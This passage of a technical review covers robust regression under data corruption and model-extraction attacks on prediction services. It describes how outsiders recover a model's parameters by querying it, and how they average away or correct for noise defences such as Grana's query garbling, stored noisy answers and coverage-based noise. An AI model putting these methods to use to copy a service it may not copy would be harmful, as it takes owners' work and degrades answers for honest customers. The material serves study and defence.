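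Step 3 can use trimming instead of Huber's loss. This is very fast but gives a weaker guarantee, with a last term of order ε^(1/4) if the output noise has bounded fourth moments. Step 3 can also minimise the sum of absolute residuals, which has no threshold to tune. The guaranteed error is then as large as the typical output noise, so this method serves mainly as a starting point.

| Method | Corruption tolerated | Error that more data cannot remove | Clean inputs | Main computing cost |
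|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed products | Up to order 1/(√k log p) | Order ε√k log p | Independent, light tails | Multiplying and sorting |
| TRIM | Depends on the guess and the leverage | Prediction error within 1% of clean in tests | No extreme leverage | Several ordinary fits |
| SEVER | A small constant fraction | Order √ε | Bounded fourth moments | A fit and a singular vector per round |
| Filtering and Huber's loss | A small constant fraction | Order ε^(3/4) | Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | Filtering and one convex fit |

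The exponent of ε makes a large difference when corruption is rare. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% divides √ε by 10 and ε^(3/4) by about 32.

Filtering also removes genuine extreme records, which can be the most informative. As Pensia and colleagues recount, Huber wrote that a statistician who finds a sizable minority in the data should disentangle it rather than suppress it. A cluster of unusual patient records may come from an attack or from a group for whom the drug works differently.

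### Why some bias remains

Some bias from contamination is unavoidable, as it is with small shifts of every input. Suppose a regression has one input, and that input and the output noise are both normal with variance 1. An adversary can make datasets with true slopes of 2 and 2.06 indistinguishable by replacing 1% of the records in each. Any estimator will then be wrong by at least 0.03 for one of them, even with unlimited data.

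Recent work has tried to get closer to this limit when there are many inputs. Liu and Novikov (2024), in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, gave an efficient algorithm for sparse regression. Its error shrinks faster than √ε, under assumptions about the inputs' fourth and eighth moments. With k relevant inputs, the algorithm needs about k⁴/ε³ records, ignoring constants and logarithms, or ten billion for ten relevant inputs and 1% corruption. *RobustLDS* (2026), a paper on using corrupted data to estimate systems that change over time, still cites an error of order √(d/m) + √ε for Huber regression with d inputs and m records.

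### When every input is noisy and a few are corrupt

These methods do not correct attenuation from classical noise. Suppose the true slope is 2, and the true inputs and the noise added to them are both normal with variance 1. Least squares then converges to a slope of 1. No records stand out for the methods to filter or trim. Normal data of this kind are indistinguishable from data with a true slope of 1 and noise only in the outputs, so Huber regression and least trimmed squares also converge to 1.

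Errors-in-variables corrections have the opposite weakness. They rely on variances and covariances, which a single extreme record can change by any amount. In 100 records from the same example, the squared inputs add up to 200, and so do the products of input and output. Subtracting the total noise variance of 100 gives the correct slope, 200/(200 − 100) = 2. If an adversary adds the point (10, −40), the uncorrected slope becomes −0.67 and the corrected one −1.0. The correction magnifies the point's effect on the slope because it makes the denominator smaller.

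Estimates from repeated readings are just as fragile. Suppose the analyst estimates the noise variance from two readings of each of 100 people, and a clerk records one person's second reading as 50 instead of 5.0. This error raises the estimated noise variance from 1 to about 11. That exceeds the recorded variance of 2, so the corrected slope changes sign, from 2 to −0.22.

Filtering the records and then subtracting the noise variance can also bias the slope estimate. If a filter removes the 1% of clean records with the most extreme inputs, the variance of the recorded inputs falls from 2 to 1.85. The slope of the recorded relation is still 1, so the covariance also falls to 1.85, and subtracting a noise variance of 1 gives an estimated slope of 1.85/0.85, or about 2.18, instead of the true 2. The correction is too strong because the removed records contained more noise than the others, so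 the noise variance of those that remain is below 1.

In this example, fitting the slope robustly and then dividing it by the attenuation factor is safer. Filtering records by their recorded inputs leaves the fitted slope at 1, and dividing by 0.5 gives 2. The factor has to come from a validation sample or repeated readings that the adversary has not touched, or from a robust estimate of the noise variance. This works for a straight line with normal inputs and noise. In a curved model, filtering would change the range of inputs used to fit the curve.

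### Trained networks

Diakonikolas and colleagues designed SEVER for any model trained by gradients, including neural networks, but tested it only on ridge regression and support vector machines, a type of linear classifier. Their theorem covers networks if the clean gradients do not vary too much. It guarantees that SEVER finds weights at which the average loss on clean data has a gradient of at most order √ε. Training a network on clean data normally stops at such a point too, but the point need not be near the best weights, and a network's weights are not identifiable in any case.

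A large network can also memorise its training data, fitting every record almost exactly, including the corrupted ones. The residuals and the gradients of the squared loss are then all close to zero, which leaves little for TRIM or SEVER to detect. The spam test had a milder version of this problem, because the first model classified some of the bad records correctly. An analyst could score the records early in training, before the network has memorised them, but the theorem applies only once the gradient is small.

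Memorisation does not affect input filtering, because the filtering does not depend on the fit. However, the filter of Pensia and colleagues assumes that the inputs have a known, simple covariance, which images and text do not have. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest training a network to turn the raw inputs into roughly independent features and applying SEVER to those. They add that the analyst would have to learn these features robustly too, since an adversary could corrupt the data used to learn them.

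## 2016 to 2020: recovering a model's parameters when its owner alters the queries

An outsider who queries somebody else's model chooses every input and knows its exact value, whereas the analysts in the previous sections had to work with whatever inputs were in their data. If the owner answers accurately, the outsider can solve for the parameters without using statistics.

### Solving for the parameters

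A linear model with d inputs has d + 1 parameters, a coefficient for each input and an intercept. Each answer gives the outsider one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine all of them. With one input, for example, the outsider can submit 0 and 1. If the answers are −1 and 2, the intercept is −1 and the slope is 3. A single query is not enough, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. The equations also have to be linearly independent. In a model with two inputs, the queries (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) reveal the sum of the two coefficients but not each coefficient.

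Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that a logistic model is just as easy to solve if the owner returns probabilities. The model's probability is p = L(a + βx), where L is the S-shaped logistic function, and taking the log-odds straightens the curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + βx.

A logistic model with the parameters above returns 0.269 for an input of 0 and 0.881 for an input of 1. The log-odds of these outputs are −1 and 2, which again give an intercept of −1 and a slope of 3.

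Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic models on public datasets, as stand-ins for private ones, and recovered each model with d + 1 queries, where d is the number of inputs to the model. The copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth on average. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train can still be cheap to copy.

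With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, but the outsider can solve them by minimising a loss, much as the owner did in training. One query per parameter was always enough. Copying a model that recognises handwritten digits on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Small neural networks were harder to copy because the search can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. For networks with 20 hidden units, an average of 5,410 queries produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. The attack still works if the owner returns only class labels, but it needed up to 100 times as many queries in these tests.

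### Independent noise in the queries

An owner can add noise to each query before the model processes it, so that an outsider has to estimate the parameters instead of solving equations for them. But if the noise has mean zero and is independent of the query, it is Berkson noise and does not bias the estimated slope of a linear model.

The noise does increase the number of queries the outsider needs. If it has standard deviation s, and the n queries have standard deviation q, the standard error of the slope is about

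βs / (q√n).

With a slope of 3 and s = q = 1, the outsider needs 900 queries to reduce the standard error to 0.1. But he also chooses q, and if the service accepts larger values, ten queries, half at −10 and half at 10, give a slightly smaller standard error.

*Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) notes that, in a model with several inputs, Berkson noise in one input leaves its coefficient unbiased if the noise is also uncorrelated with the other inputs. An owner can deliberately break this condition. Suppose the hidden model is y = 3x₁, and a second input x₂ has no effect. If the owner adds half of x₂ to x₁ before processing each query, the answers are 3x₁ + 1.5x₂, and the outsider will conclude that x₂ affects the output.

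### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

In a logistic model, the effect of independent noise depends on whether the outsider averages the returned probabilities or their log-odds. Suppose the intercept is 0, the slope is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The outsider submits an input of 1 twice, and the noise happens to be +1 the first time and −1 the second. The model therefore receives 2 and 0, and returns 0.998 and 0.5. These probabilities average 0.749, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.09. But the log-odds of the separate answers are 6 and 0, which average 3, the correct value for an input of 1.

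Over many queries with normal noise, an outsider who averages the probabilities gets a slope near 1.4. The logistic-normal approximation from the section on nonlinear models gives 3/√(1 + 9π/8), or 1.41. An outsider who takes the log-odds of every answer gets a + βw + βu, where w is the query and u is the noise. This is a linear model with output noise, so the slope converges to 3. *Bayesian analysis of measurement error models using INLA* (2013) describes logistic estimates under Berkson noise as only approximately consistent, but ordinary logistic regression has only yes-or-no outcomes, which reveal much less than the exact probabilities this owner returns.

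If the owner returns only labels, the outsider has no log-odds to average. Consider a service that draws each label at random, returning 1 with the probability the model assigns to it. The frequency of 1s at each query converges to the averaged probability, so the fitted slope is again about 1.4. An outsider who knows the standard deviation s of the noise can solve the approximation for the true slope:

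β = b / √(1 − πb²s²/8),

where b is the fitted slope. With b = 1.41 and s = 1, this gives 3. The correction is very sensitive to s, however. Assuming 0.9 gives a slope of 2.3, and assuming 1.1 gives 5.9.

Shklyar (2015), in *Identifiability of logistic regression with homoscedastic error*, showed that random labels at two different inputs are enough in principle to identify the intercept and the slope if the noise is normal with known variance. If the variance is unknown, four different inputs are enough, because two logistic curves blurred by different amounts of noise can cross at most three times.

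But the outsider has to tell very similar curves apart. With a slope of 3 and noise of variance 1, the frequency of 1s is 0.806 at an input of 1 and 0.994 at an input of 3. A logistic curve with a slope of 1.41 and no noise gives 0.804 and 0.986. Shklyar notes that maximum likelihood seems to be unstable when the variance is unknown, so in practice the outsider needs to know it. In a probit model, which uses the cumulative normal curve in place of L, normal noise turns a steep curve into a flatter one of the same kind, so even unlimited labels would not distinguish a steep curve with noise from a flatter one without it.

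A service may instead always return the more probable label. The label depends only on whether a + βx is positive, so doubling both a and β doesn't change it. With or without noise, the outsider can find the input at which the label switches but not the slope β.

### A kink under noise

A ReLU unit with a positive weight β outputs max(0, βx), which has a kink at zero. If the owner adds normal noise with standard deviation s to each query, the average answer to a query w is

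β[wΦ(w/s) + sφ(w/s)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and φ is the normal density. The slope of this average is βΦ(w/s), so it rises smoothly from 0 to β instead of jumping. The table shows the result for β = 3 and s = 1.

| Query | Answer without noise | Average answer with noise | Slope of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
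| 1 | 3 | 3.25 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 9 | 9.00 | 3.00 |

The noise blurs the kink but has almost no effect three standard deviations away from it. An outsider who queries there recovers the slope of 3 and finds the kink by extending the two straight parts until they meet.

A network has many units and so many kinks. If the noise is wider than the gaps between them, no straight parts remain, and the outsider has to undo the blur. Deconvolution can do this, but it converges very slowly when the noise is normally distributed. This much noise also changes the answers that honest customers get.

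### Stretching the queries

Grana's garbling function, which biases a linear fit by stretching the queries, is

g(x) = (1 + γ)x + γλε,

where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution and the owner chooses the constants γ and λ. With γ = 0.2, the owner moves a query of 5 up by 1 on average and a query of −5 down by 1. If the queries average zero, so do the alterations.

If the hidden model is α + βx, the answer to a query x is

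α + (1 + γ)βx + βγλε.

This is a linear model with slope (1 + γ)β and ordinary output noise. The outsider's least-squares slope is therefore centred on (1 + γ)β at any sample size, and the asymptotic bias is βγ.

Honest customers bear the cost, because the owner cannot tell them from the outsider. The squared difference between the answers with and without garbling averages

(βγ)²(var(x) + λ²).

Suppose β = 3, γ = 0.2, λ = 1 and var(x) = 1. The outsider's slope converges to 3.6, a bias of 0.6. The customers' mean squared error is 0.36 × 2 = 0.72, which is 8% of the ungarbled answers' variance of 9.

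The formula holds only if the queries have mean zero, because the error depends on the average of x². If the queries had mean 5 and variance 1, the average of x² would be 26 and the error would be 9.72, which is more than the variance of the answers. The owner can avoid this by stretching the queries around their average instead of around zero.

Setting λ to zero would halve the error in the example without changing the bias. Grana gives three reasons for not doing so. The random part makes estimates from small samples less accurate, it makes the altered model harder to copy, and it leaves the outsider with a second unknown constant. The first reason carries little weight here. Grana's formula for the outsider's mean squared error with n queries is

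(βγ)² + (βγλ)² × the average of 1/Σx².

With 100 normally distributed queries, the outsider's error is 0.36 + 0.0037. The random part accounts for only 1% of this error, compared with half of the customers' error.

In a linear model, altering the queries gives the owner no advantage over altering the answers. The owner could produce the same distribution of answers by multiplying the slope by 1.2 and adding noise to the output. The choice between them matters in nonlinear models and in models with several inputs.

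### Where the distortion costs least

With a logistic model, an outsider who converts the probabilities to log-odds again gets a slope of (1 + γ)β. But the error in the probabilities customers receive can be small, because the garbling moves queries most at the extremes, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. If a customer's query moves from 4 to 4.8, the probability barely changes because it was already close to 1.

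Grana plotted this for α = 2, β = 3, λ = 1 and queries with variance 8.3. If the queries are spread evenly between −5 and 5, which gives this variance, γ = 0.2 produces a mean squared error of 3.36 in the log-odds but only about 0.002 in the probabilities. The gap is partly due to scale, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The error is 4.5% of the variance of the ungarbled answers for the log-odds and about 1.1% for the probabilities.

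The advantage depends on where the queries lie, because the probabilities change more when most queries fall on the steep part of the curve. Grana left open the best form of the garbling function, but one improvement follows from the algebra. If the owner sets λ to zero and stretches the queries around the point where the probability is one half, the log-odds become (1 + γ)(α + βx). Their sign stays the same, so the more probable label never changes and customers who need only the label are unaffected. Customers who need the probability get an exaggerated figure, such as 0.917 instead of 0.881.

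**Correlated inputs.** When a linear model has two inputs, the owner can make the errors from one cancel those from the other. Write b₁ = β₁γ₁ and b₂ = β₂γ₂ for the biases in the two coefficients. Grana gives the customers' mean squared error as

b₁²var(x₁) + b₂²var(x₂) + 2b₁b₂cov(x₁, x₂) + λ²(b₁ + b₂)².

The owner can make the third term negative by choosing the signs of γ₁ and γ₂ so that b₁b₂ and the covariance have opposite signs. Let both coefficients be 3, both variances 1 and the correlation 0.8. With γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = −0.2, the outsider's coefficients converge to 3.6 and 2.4. A customer with a high x₁ usually has a high x₂ too, so the error from overstating the first coefficient nearly cancels the error from understating the second.

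The last term in the formula is doubtful. Grana writes that the owner perturbs each input independently, and a term in a footnote on models with more inputs also implies separate noise for each. With separate noise, the last term for two inputs would be λ²(b₁² + b₂²). But the proof uses a single ε for both inputs, which gives the term above. The choice makes a large difference, as the table shows.

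| Signs of γ₁ and γ₂ | Error with λ = 0 | Error with λ = 1, shared noise | Error with λ = 1, separate noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.30 | 2.74 | 2.02 |
| Opposite | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

When the signs are opposite, the shared noise cancels completely, so the answers are exact values of a linear model with coefficients 3.6 and 2.4. The outsider needs only three queries to solve for the coefficients. Separate noise prevents this but makes the customers' error six times as large.

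The cancellation also works only for typical customers. The two errors cancel exactly for a query of (2, 2), but they add up to 2.4 for the unusual query (2, −2).

### What a better-informed outsider can recover

An outsider who knows γ can divide the fitted slope by 1 + γ. Knowing λ is almost as useful. The answers scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation that converges to the absolute value of βγλ, and dividing this by λ gives the size of the bias. Grana therefore recovers the slope as

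β = fitted slope − residual standard deviation / λ.

(The proposition omits the division by λ, but its proof includes it.) In the example, this gives 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.

However, the scatter does not show the direction of the bias. If γ is −0.2, the fitted slope is 2.4 and the residual standard deviation is still 0.6. The formula then subtracts 0.6 and returns 1.8, when adding 0.6 would have given the correct slope of 3. Knowing λ therefore narrows the slope to two candidates, and the outsider needs the sign of γ, or perhaps a rough estimate of the slope from another source, to choose between them.

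Grana suggests that an owner facing a sophisticated outsider would choose γ and λ at random. The protection then depends on how often the owner draws new values:

- If he draws a new γ with mean zero for every query, the stretches average out and the fitted slope converges to the true slope of 3.
- If he draws one γ for each customer, an outsider can open several accounts. With γ equally likely to be 0.2 or −0.2, the average of the fitted slopes from 25 accounts has a standard error of only 0.12.
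- If he uses the same γ for everybody, one unaltered answer can give it away. The average answer to a query of 0 is the true intercept, because stretching does not move zero. A correct answer at any other input, perhaps from an example in the service's documentation, then determines the slope.

The garbling also leaves some facts about the model visible. An input with no effect still gets a coefficient of zero, and every coefficient keeps its sign as long as γ is above −1. If the owner uses the same γ for all inputs, the ratios between the coefficients are also correct, so an outsider can tell which inputs matter most.

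### Hidden parameters and a working copy

With enough queries, the outsider learns the function that the owner serves. Grana acknowledges this and aims only to protect the parameters of the original model. But an outsider who wants to stop paying for queries does not need those parameters, because a line with a slope of 3.6 gives him the same answers, on average, as paying customers get.

His copy ends up more accurate than the service because fitting a line averages away the random part of the garbling. The copy's mean squared error relative to the hidden model is 0.36, compared with 0.72 for the answers the owner sells. The random part does delay copying, as Grana intended.

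The method is better suited to a parameter that is valuable in itself, such as the effect of an advertisement on sales. In the linear example, a rival firm would overestimate this effect by 20%. An honest customer who compares the service's answers with and without the advertisement would make the same error, so the owner cannot hide the true effect from rivals while selling it to customers.

The distinction between parameters and behaviour is sharper for neural networks. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four goals an outsider might have: recovering the exact weights, building a network that gives the same answer to every possible input, building one that agrees with the original on typical inputs (including its mistakes), or building one that is merely good at the task. The first goal is impossible for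 ReLU networks even if the owner does nothing, because their weights are not identifiable, so the owner gains little by hiding the weights alone.

Jagielski and colleagues achieved the second goal for networks with two layers, using answers in double precision (about 16 significant digits). Noise in the queries would probably disrupt an attack that needs such exact answers. It would be less of an obstacle to someone who uses the noisy answers to train a copy that does the same task.

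### Later theory

*Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, also from 2020, considers an owner who randomly replaces each query with another before the model processes it. The owner tries to keep the answers close to the originals while reducing the mutual information between the submitted query and its replacement, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. If the model gives one definite answer to each query, the best rule favours replacements with the same answer. Such a replacement leaves the outsider's data unchanged, so he can still solve for the parameters. Low mutual information therefore does not guarantee that his estimates will be biased. How it affects their convergence remained an open question, and the experiments altered only the answers, not the queries.

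Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, also studied altered answers, but their measure of a defence applies to Grana's method too. They compare the outsider's squared error with the mean squared change in the answers, which represents the harm to customers. When the owner adds independent noise, the outsider's error shrinks to zero as the number of queries grows. When the owner adds a constant to every answer, the error stays as large as the change in the answers, because the outsider learns the function plus the constant. By this measure, Grana's garbling is as good as adding a constant when λ = 0, since the error and the change are both 0.36 in the example, and half as good when λ = 1.

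Wang and colleagues proved that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor against an outsider who estimates each value by averaging the answers to the nearest queries. An owner can do much better against some other methods if he knows which one the outsider uses. For example, if the outsider fits polynomials and chooses the degree by a standard criterion, the owner can add small changes, calculated from the queries, that make the outsider choose too high a degree. As the outsider submits more queries, the ratio of his error to the error the changes cause for customers can grow without limit.

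Grana called for experiments with real data and complex models such as neural networks, and for an analysis in which the owner and the outsider each anticipate the other's strategy. No published work seems to have tested the garbling function on real queries or a neural network.

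## 2020 to 2026: what noisy answers cost someone copying a model

In four recent studies of noise as a defence against copying, researchers altered the model's answers, or the intermediate values used to calculate them, and measured how much worse a copy became. They left the outsider's queries unchanged. Their results on repeated queries seem to conflict, but the algebra of a straight-line fit explains most of the disagreement.

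### The price of independent noise

Suppose the hidden model is y = α + βx. The owner adds noise e to every answer, with mean zero and standard deviation s, and draws it independently of the query and of the other answers. If the outsider fits a line to n different queries, the least-squares formula gives

fitted slope = β + Σ(x − x̄)e / Σ(x − x̄)².

The second term averages zero, so the noise causes no bias. The variance of this term is s²/Σ(x − x̄)², and the sum in the denominator is n times the variance of the queries. The standard error of the slope is therefore

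s / (sd(x)√n).

With s = 2 and queries of standard deviation 1, for example, 400 queries give a standard error of 0.1. If the owner doubles the noise, the outsider needs 1,600 queries for the same accuracy. Noise of this kind therefore only slows the outsider down.

The outsider can also submit k different queries M times each and average the answers. The noise in each average has standard deviation s/√M, so the standard error becomes s/(sd(x)√(kM)), which depends on k and M only through the total number of queries, kM. For a straight line, 100 inputs submitted 16 times each give the same standard error as 1,600 inputs submitted once each, if both sets are equally spread out.

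A line has only two parameters, but a neural network has to learn the shape of a function everywhere, and repeating a query gives no information about the function at other inputs. A copied network can therefore be wrong because the answers were noisy or because the copier queried too few different inputs.

### Three experiments with repeated queries

**More queries for the same inputs.** A classifier calculates a score, called a logit, for every class and picks the class with the highest score. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added independent normal noise to the logits. They judged copies by the share of test cases each copy classified correctly.

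They also proved a limit on what repeats can achieve. If an outsider submits one input M times and the noise has variance σ², no way of combining the answers has a worst-case mean squared error below σ²/M per logit. The proof supposes that the true logit is itself normally distributed with mean 0 and variance ρ². The best possible estimate then has a mean squared error of

ρ²σ² / (Mρ² + σ²),

and the worst case cannot be better than this average. As ρ grows, the expression approaches σ²/M. The plain average of the answers achieves this limit, so reducing the noise variance to a sixteenth takes 16 repeats and no cleverer method needs fewer. The proof covers only a single input. As Wang and colleagues point out, it does not limit a copy that learns from many inputs, because training pools information across them.

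The experiment used 25,000 small photographs from 100 classes to train a classifier and 25,000 others as queries. The noise lowered the service's accuracy from 64.0% to about 47%.

| Queries per photograph | Total queries | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 54.3% |
| 4 | 100,000 | 56.9% |
| 8 | 200,000 | 59.2% |
| 16 | 400,000 | 60.4% |

A copy of the undefended service reached 60.5% accuracy, so 16 repeats removed almost all of the noise's effect. When the service returned only the winning class, repeats helped more slowly, raising the copy's accuracy from 44.9% with one query per photograph to 56.0% with 64.

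Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CREDIT* that repeating queries for the same input made the copy much less accurate. Their paper is mainly about how an owner can prove that a suspicious model is a copy. They added normal noise to the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network calculates in a hidden layer. They fixed the total number of queries, so each repeat left one fewer for new inputs. The copy's accuracy fell from 73.0% with one query per input to 51.3% with two, 28.3% with four and 17.2% with ten.

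Shen and colleagues conclude that averaging is economically impractical. That holds for their budget, but the test has no control in which copies learn from the same inputs without noise. Most of the fall probably came from losing nine tenths of the inputs. In their main tests, the noise lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by only 0.2 to 1.2 points, so if they used similar noise here, there was little for averaging to remove.

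The two experiments are compatible, because one held the inputs fixed and the other held the budget fixed. Repeating queries makes sense for an outsider who has run out of new inputs but can still make more queries. Some outsiders can make a great many. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic of coordinated campaigns to reproduce the capabilities of its model Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 accounts. That is far more than the 400,000 queries in the last row of their table, although copying a language model differs from copying an image classifier.

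**Noise that grows with the queries.** *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026; first released in 2025) studies networks that classify the points of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by shared authors. The model's owner divides the graph into communities of closely linked points and tracks what fraction of them each account's queries have covered. The noise added to the embeddings grows steeply with this fraction. With the settings for the paper's main dataset, its standard deviation is about 0.001 when an account has covered 20% of the communities and 1 at 40%.

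Copies were judged by their accuracy and by how often they agreed with the original. In one test, the defence reduced the copy's accuracy from 87% to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three classes. Repeating every query up to 200 times hardly improved the copy. Repeating it 1,000 times did help, but even after 2,000 repeats the copy was about 14% less accurate than without the defence.

The reason may be that there was more noise to remove. Averaging 200 answers divides the noise's standard deviation by about 14, and averaging 2,000 divides it by about 45. In a separate test with the same noise for every account, a standard deviation of 0.05 hardly harmed the copy. Reaching that level takes 400 repeats if the standard deviation starts at 1, and 10,000 if it starts at 5. The outsider in the main test had only 226 different inputs, so repeating each one 2,000 times took 452,000 queries,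 slightly more than Wang and colleagues used when they submitted every photograph 16 times.

Xu and colleagues used a different kind of noise when the service returned class probabilities. The owner sometimes swaps the probability of the predicted class with that of a randomly chosen class, and the chance of a swap rises with coverage. This noise does not average to zero, so an outsider who averages many answers gets biased probabilities, though the predicted class still comes first. For example, if the chance of a swap is one half, true probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 average 0.62, 0.20 and 0.18.

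### Stored answers

An owner can make repeated queries useless by storing the noisy answer to each input and returning that same answer every time. Seeding the random number generator from the input has the same effect without storage. When Wang and colleagues did this, 16 queries per photograph produced a copy with 50.3% accuracy, no better than one query per photograph.

But the outsider can still average over different inputs when answers are stored, because the standard error formula only requires independent noise across different queries. Repeating a query no longer reduces the error, so the standard error for k different inputs is s/(sd(x)√k). The table again uses s = 2 and sd(x) = 1.

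| Different inputs | Queries per input | Standard error, fresh noise | Standard error, stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Storing the answers does not hinder an outsider who has 1,600 different inputs. A similar effect appears in neural networks trained on the photographs. Three copies that learned from one noisy answer per photograph reached accuracies of 49.3% to 51.5%, although the service's own accuracy had fallen to 47.2%. Wang and colleagues estimate that training on many photographs recovered about 40% of the accuracy the service had lost. They also warn that near-duplicate inputs get separate noise, so storing answers does not rule out averaging around a single input.

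To prevent this averaging, the owner must give many inputs the same noise. Suppose he divides the range of queries into m equal groups and stores one noise value for each group. More queries from the same group then add no information about its noise, and the slope's typical error levels off near s/(sd(x)√m). With s = 2 and 25 groups, it stays around 0.4 however many queries the outsider submits. The noise now causes an asymptotic bias, whose size and direction depend on the noise values he drew.

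The harm to customers is large, because their answers have a mean squared error of 4. Without a random part, Grana's garbling function, which stretches the queries, produced a larger bias of 0.6 with an error of only 0.36.

**Shared noise near a tie.** In *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) found that shared noise does less harm when it is added near a tie between decisions. They studied services that predict the costs of several options from a customer's details and return the lowest-cost decision that the constraints allow, such as which types of video to show when space is limited. The hidden prediction model is linear, and the outsider sees only the decisions.

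Doubling every predicted cost leaves all the decisions unchanged, so the coefficients can be identified at most up to a common factor. If the service can accept or reject each option separately, even the ratios between options cannot be identified, because each choice depends only on whether that option's cost is positive or negative. Elmachtoub and colleagues proved that adding a budget, which makes the options compete, is enough to identify the coefficients up to a common factor.

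Their defence alters the final decision, but only when another decision is nearly as good. It has three steps:

1. Find the neighbouring decisions that would become optimal if the direction of the predicted costs changed by an angle of at most ε.
2. Choose at random among these and the best decision.
3. Store the choice, and return it whenever the same set of candidates comes up again.

Many different inputs produce the same set of candidates, so they get the same stored answer. When the choice is between two options and their costs are plotted on the two axes of a graph, the border between the options lies at 45 degrees, where the costs are equal. If ε is 2 degrees and the owner has stored the first option, the service keeps returning that option until the angle reaches 47 degrees. An outsider who assumes the answers are exact will conclude that the border lies where one cost is 7% higher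 than the other. More queries will not correct this error, because they only locate the false border more precisely.

With many borders, the random choices shift some borders one way and some the other, so a fit across all of them can average out part of the error. The number of borders then corresponds to m in the example with groups.

In simulations with ten inputs and five options, copies of the undefended service had almost no error after 3,000 queries. With ε = 0.0015 radians, the error still fell as the budget grew, but at 3,000 queries it remained higher than without the defence for all three ways of choosing queries. Each result is the median of only five runs. Elmachtoub and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the error that no number of queries can remove. It equals the average, over all inputs, of

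ψ × (1 − 1/c),

where ψ is the angle between the predicted costs and the nearest border and c is the number of candidate decisions. The limit applies only to copies whose own predictions make all the service's answers optimal, including the altered ones. The analysis of an outsider who allows for the defence is left to future work.

### Correct labels and wrong parameters

None of the four studies altered the inputs, and only one used a measure close to parameter error.

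| Study | What the researchers altered | How they judged the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Internal scores | Behaviour: accuracy |
| Shen and colleagues | Internal embeddings | Behaviour: accuracy |
| Xu and colleagues | Final answers or internal embeddings, depending on the service | Behaviour: accuracy and agreement with the original |
| Elmachtoub and colleagues | Final decisions | Angle between predicted costs, which is close to comparing parameters up to scale |

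A copy can learn biased probabilities without losing any accuracy. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the first class's logit is higher by 2, so its probability is 0.88. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each logit gives their difference a variance of 2, which lowers the average probability to about 0.82, by the approximation for logistic curves. With unlimited data, a copy trained on these noisy probabilities will learn 0.82 instead of 0.88, but it will still choose the right class every time.

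Conversely, a network copied from too few inputs may classify badly because its estimates vary greatly, even if the noise causes no bias. The low accuracies in these experiments therefore do not show that any parameter would converge to a wrong value. To show that, researchers would have to compare the copy's parameters with the known ones, or at least compare the copy with the original function, as the number of different inputs grows.

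### What ordinary users lose

An honest customer usually wants one answer about one case, so they cannot average out the noise. If the model is a straight line and the noise has standard deviation s, the customer's mean squared error stays at s², while that of the outsider's line fitted to n queries is about 2s²/n. With s = 2 and 400 queries, these are 4 and 0.02. If the service stores each answer and returns it for repeat queries, the customer can no longer reduce the noise by asking twice.

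Owners can spare most customers by adding noise only to the answers given to suspicious accounts. Wang and colleagues designed their noise for accounts flagged by a detector, and they choose its strength from a target accuracy, which their method hit to within about 1% on average. However, the detector can flag an honest customer by mistake. At the setting that leaves three quarters of the original accuracy, the noise changed the predicted class of 42.6% of all photographs and 72.8% of the fifth that the classifier was least certain about. Customers who use the full scores notice the noise at much milder settings. Wang and colleagues recommend that owners audit the detector and avoid using this kind of noise in safety-critical services.

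Strong protection against copying required heavy noise. In one test, three small language models learned from a larger one's scores on 12,042 exam questions. Without noise, their accuracy rose by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With heavy noise, the first gained 2.3 points and the other two lost slightly, but the noise also lowered the larger model's own accuracy from 72.0% to 53.1%.

In tests by Xu and colleagues, adding the same amount of noise for every customer worked badly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 left one type of network almost as useful to customers as before, but a copy still reached 87% accuracy. A standard deviation of 5 reduced the copy's accuracy to 36%, but also reduced the service's to 37%. When the noise instead grew with a customer's coverage, the copy's accuracy also fell to about 37%, while customers who stayed within one community still got 89%. Honest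 customers with broad interests also get noisier answers under this method, because their queries resemble those of someone copying the model.

Shen and colleagues add noise for every user, but so little that it mainly helps identify copies afterwards. The noise caused small losses for image classifiers and losses of up to 4.1 points for some graph classifiers.

The defence of Elmachtoub and colleagues also applies to everybody, but it changes only decisions that were nearly tied. They proved that the average increase in predicted cost is at most

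Lε × the average length of the cost vector,

where L is the largest distance between two allowed decisions. In the simulations with five options, L is at most √5, so with ε = 0.0015 the increase is at most 0.34% of that average length. They also tested the defence on video recommendations, using records from 1,000 users. Larger values of ε made the copies less accurate and the recommendations worse. That loss is in predicted clicks, so the test does not show how many real clicks the service would lose.

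## 2020 to 2026: regressions on inputs noised for privacy or produced by AI models

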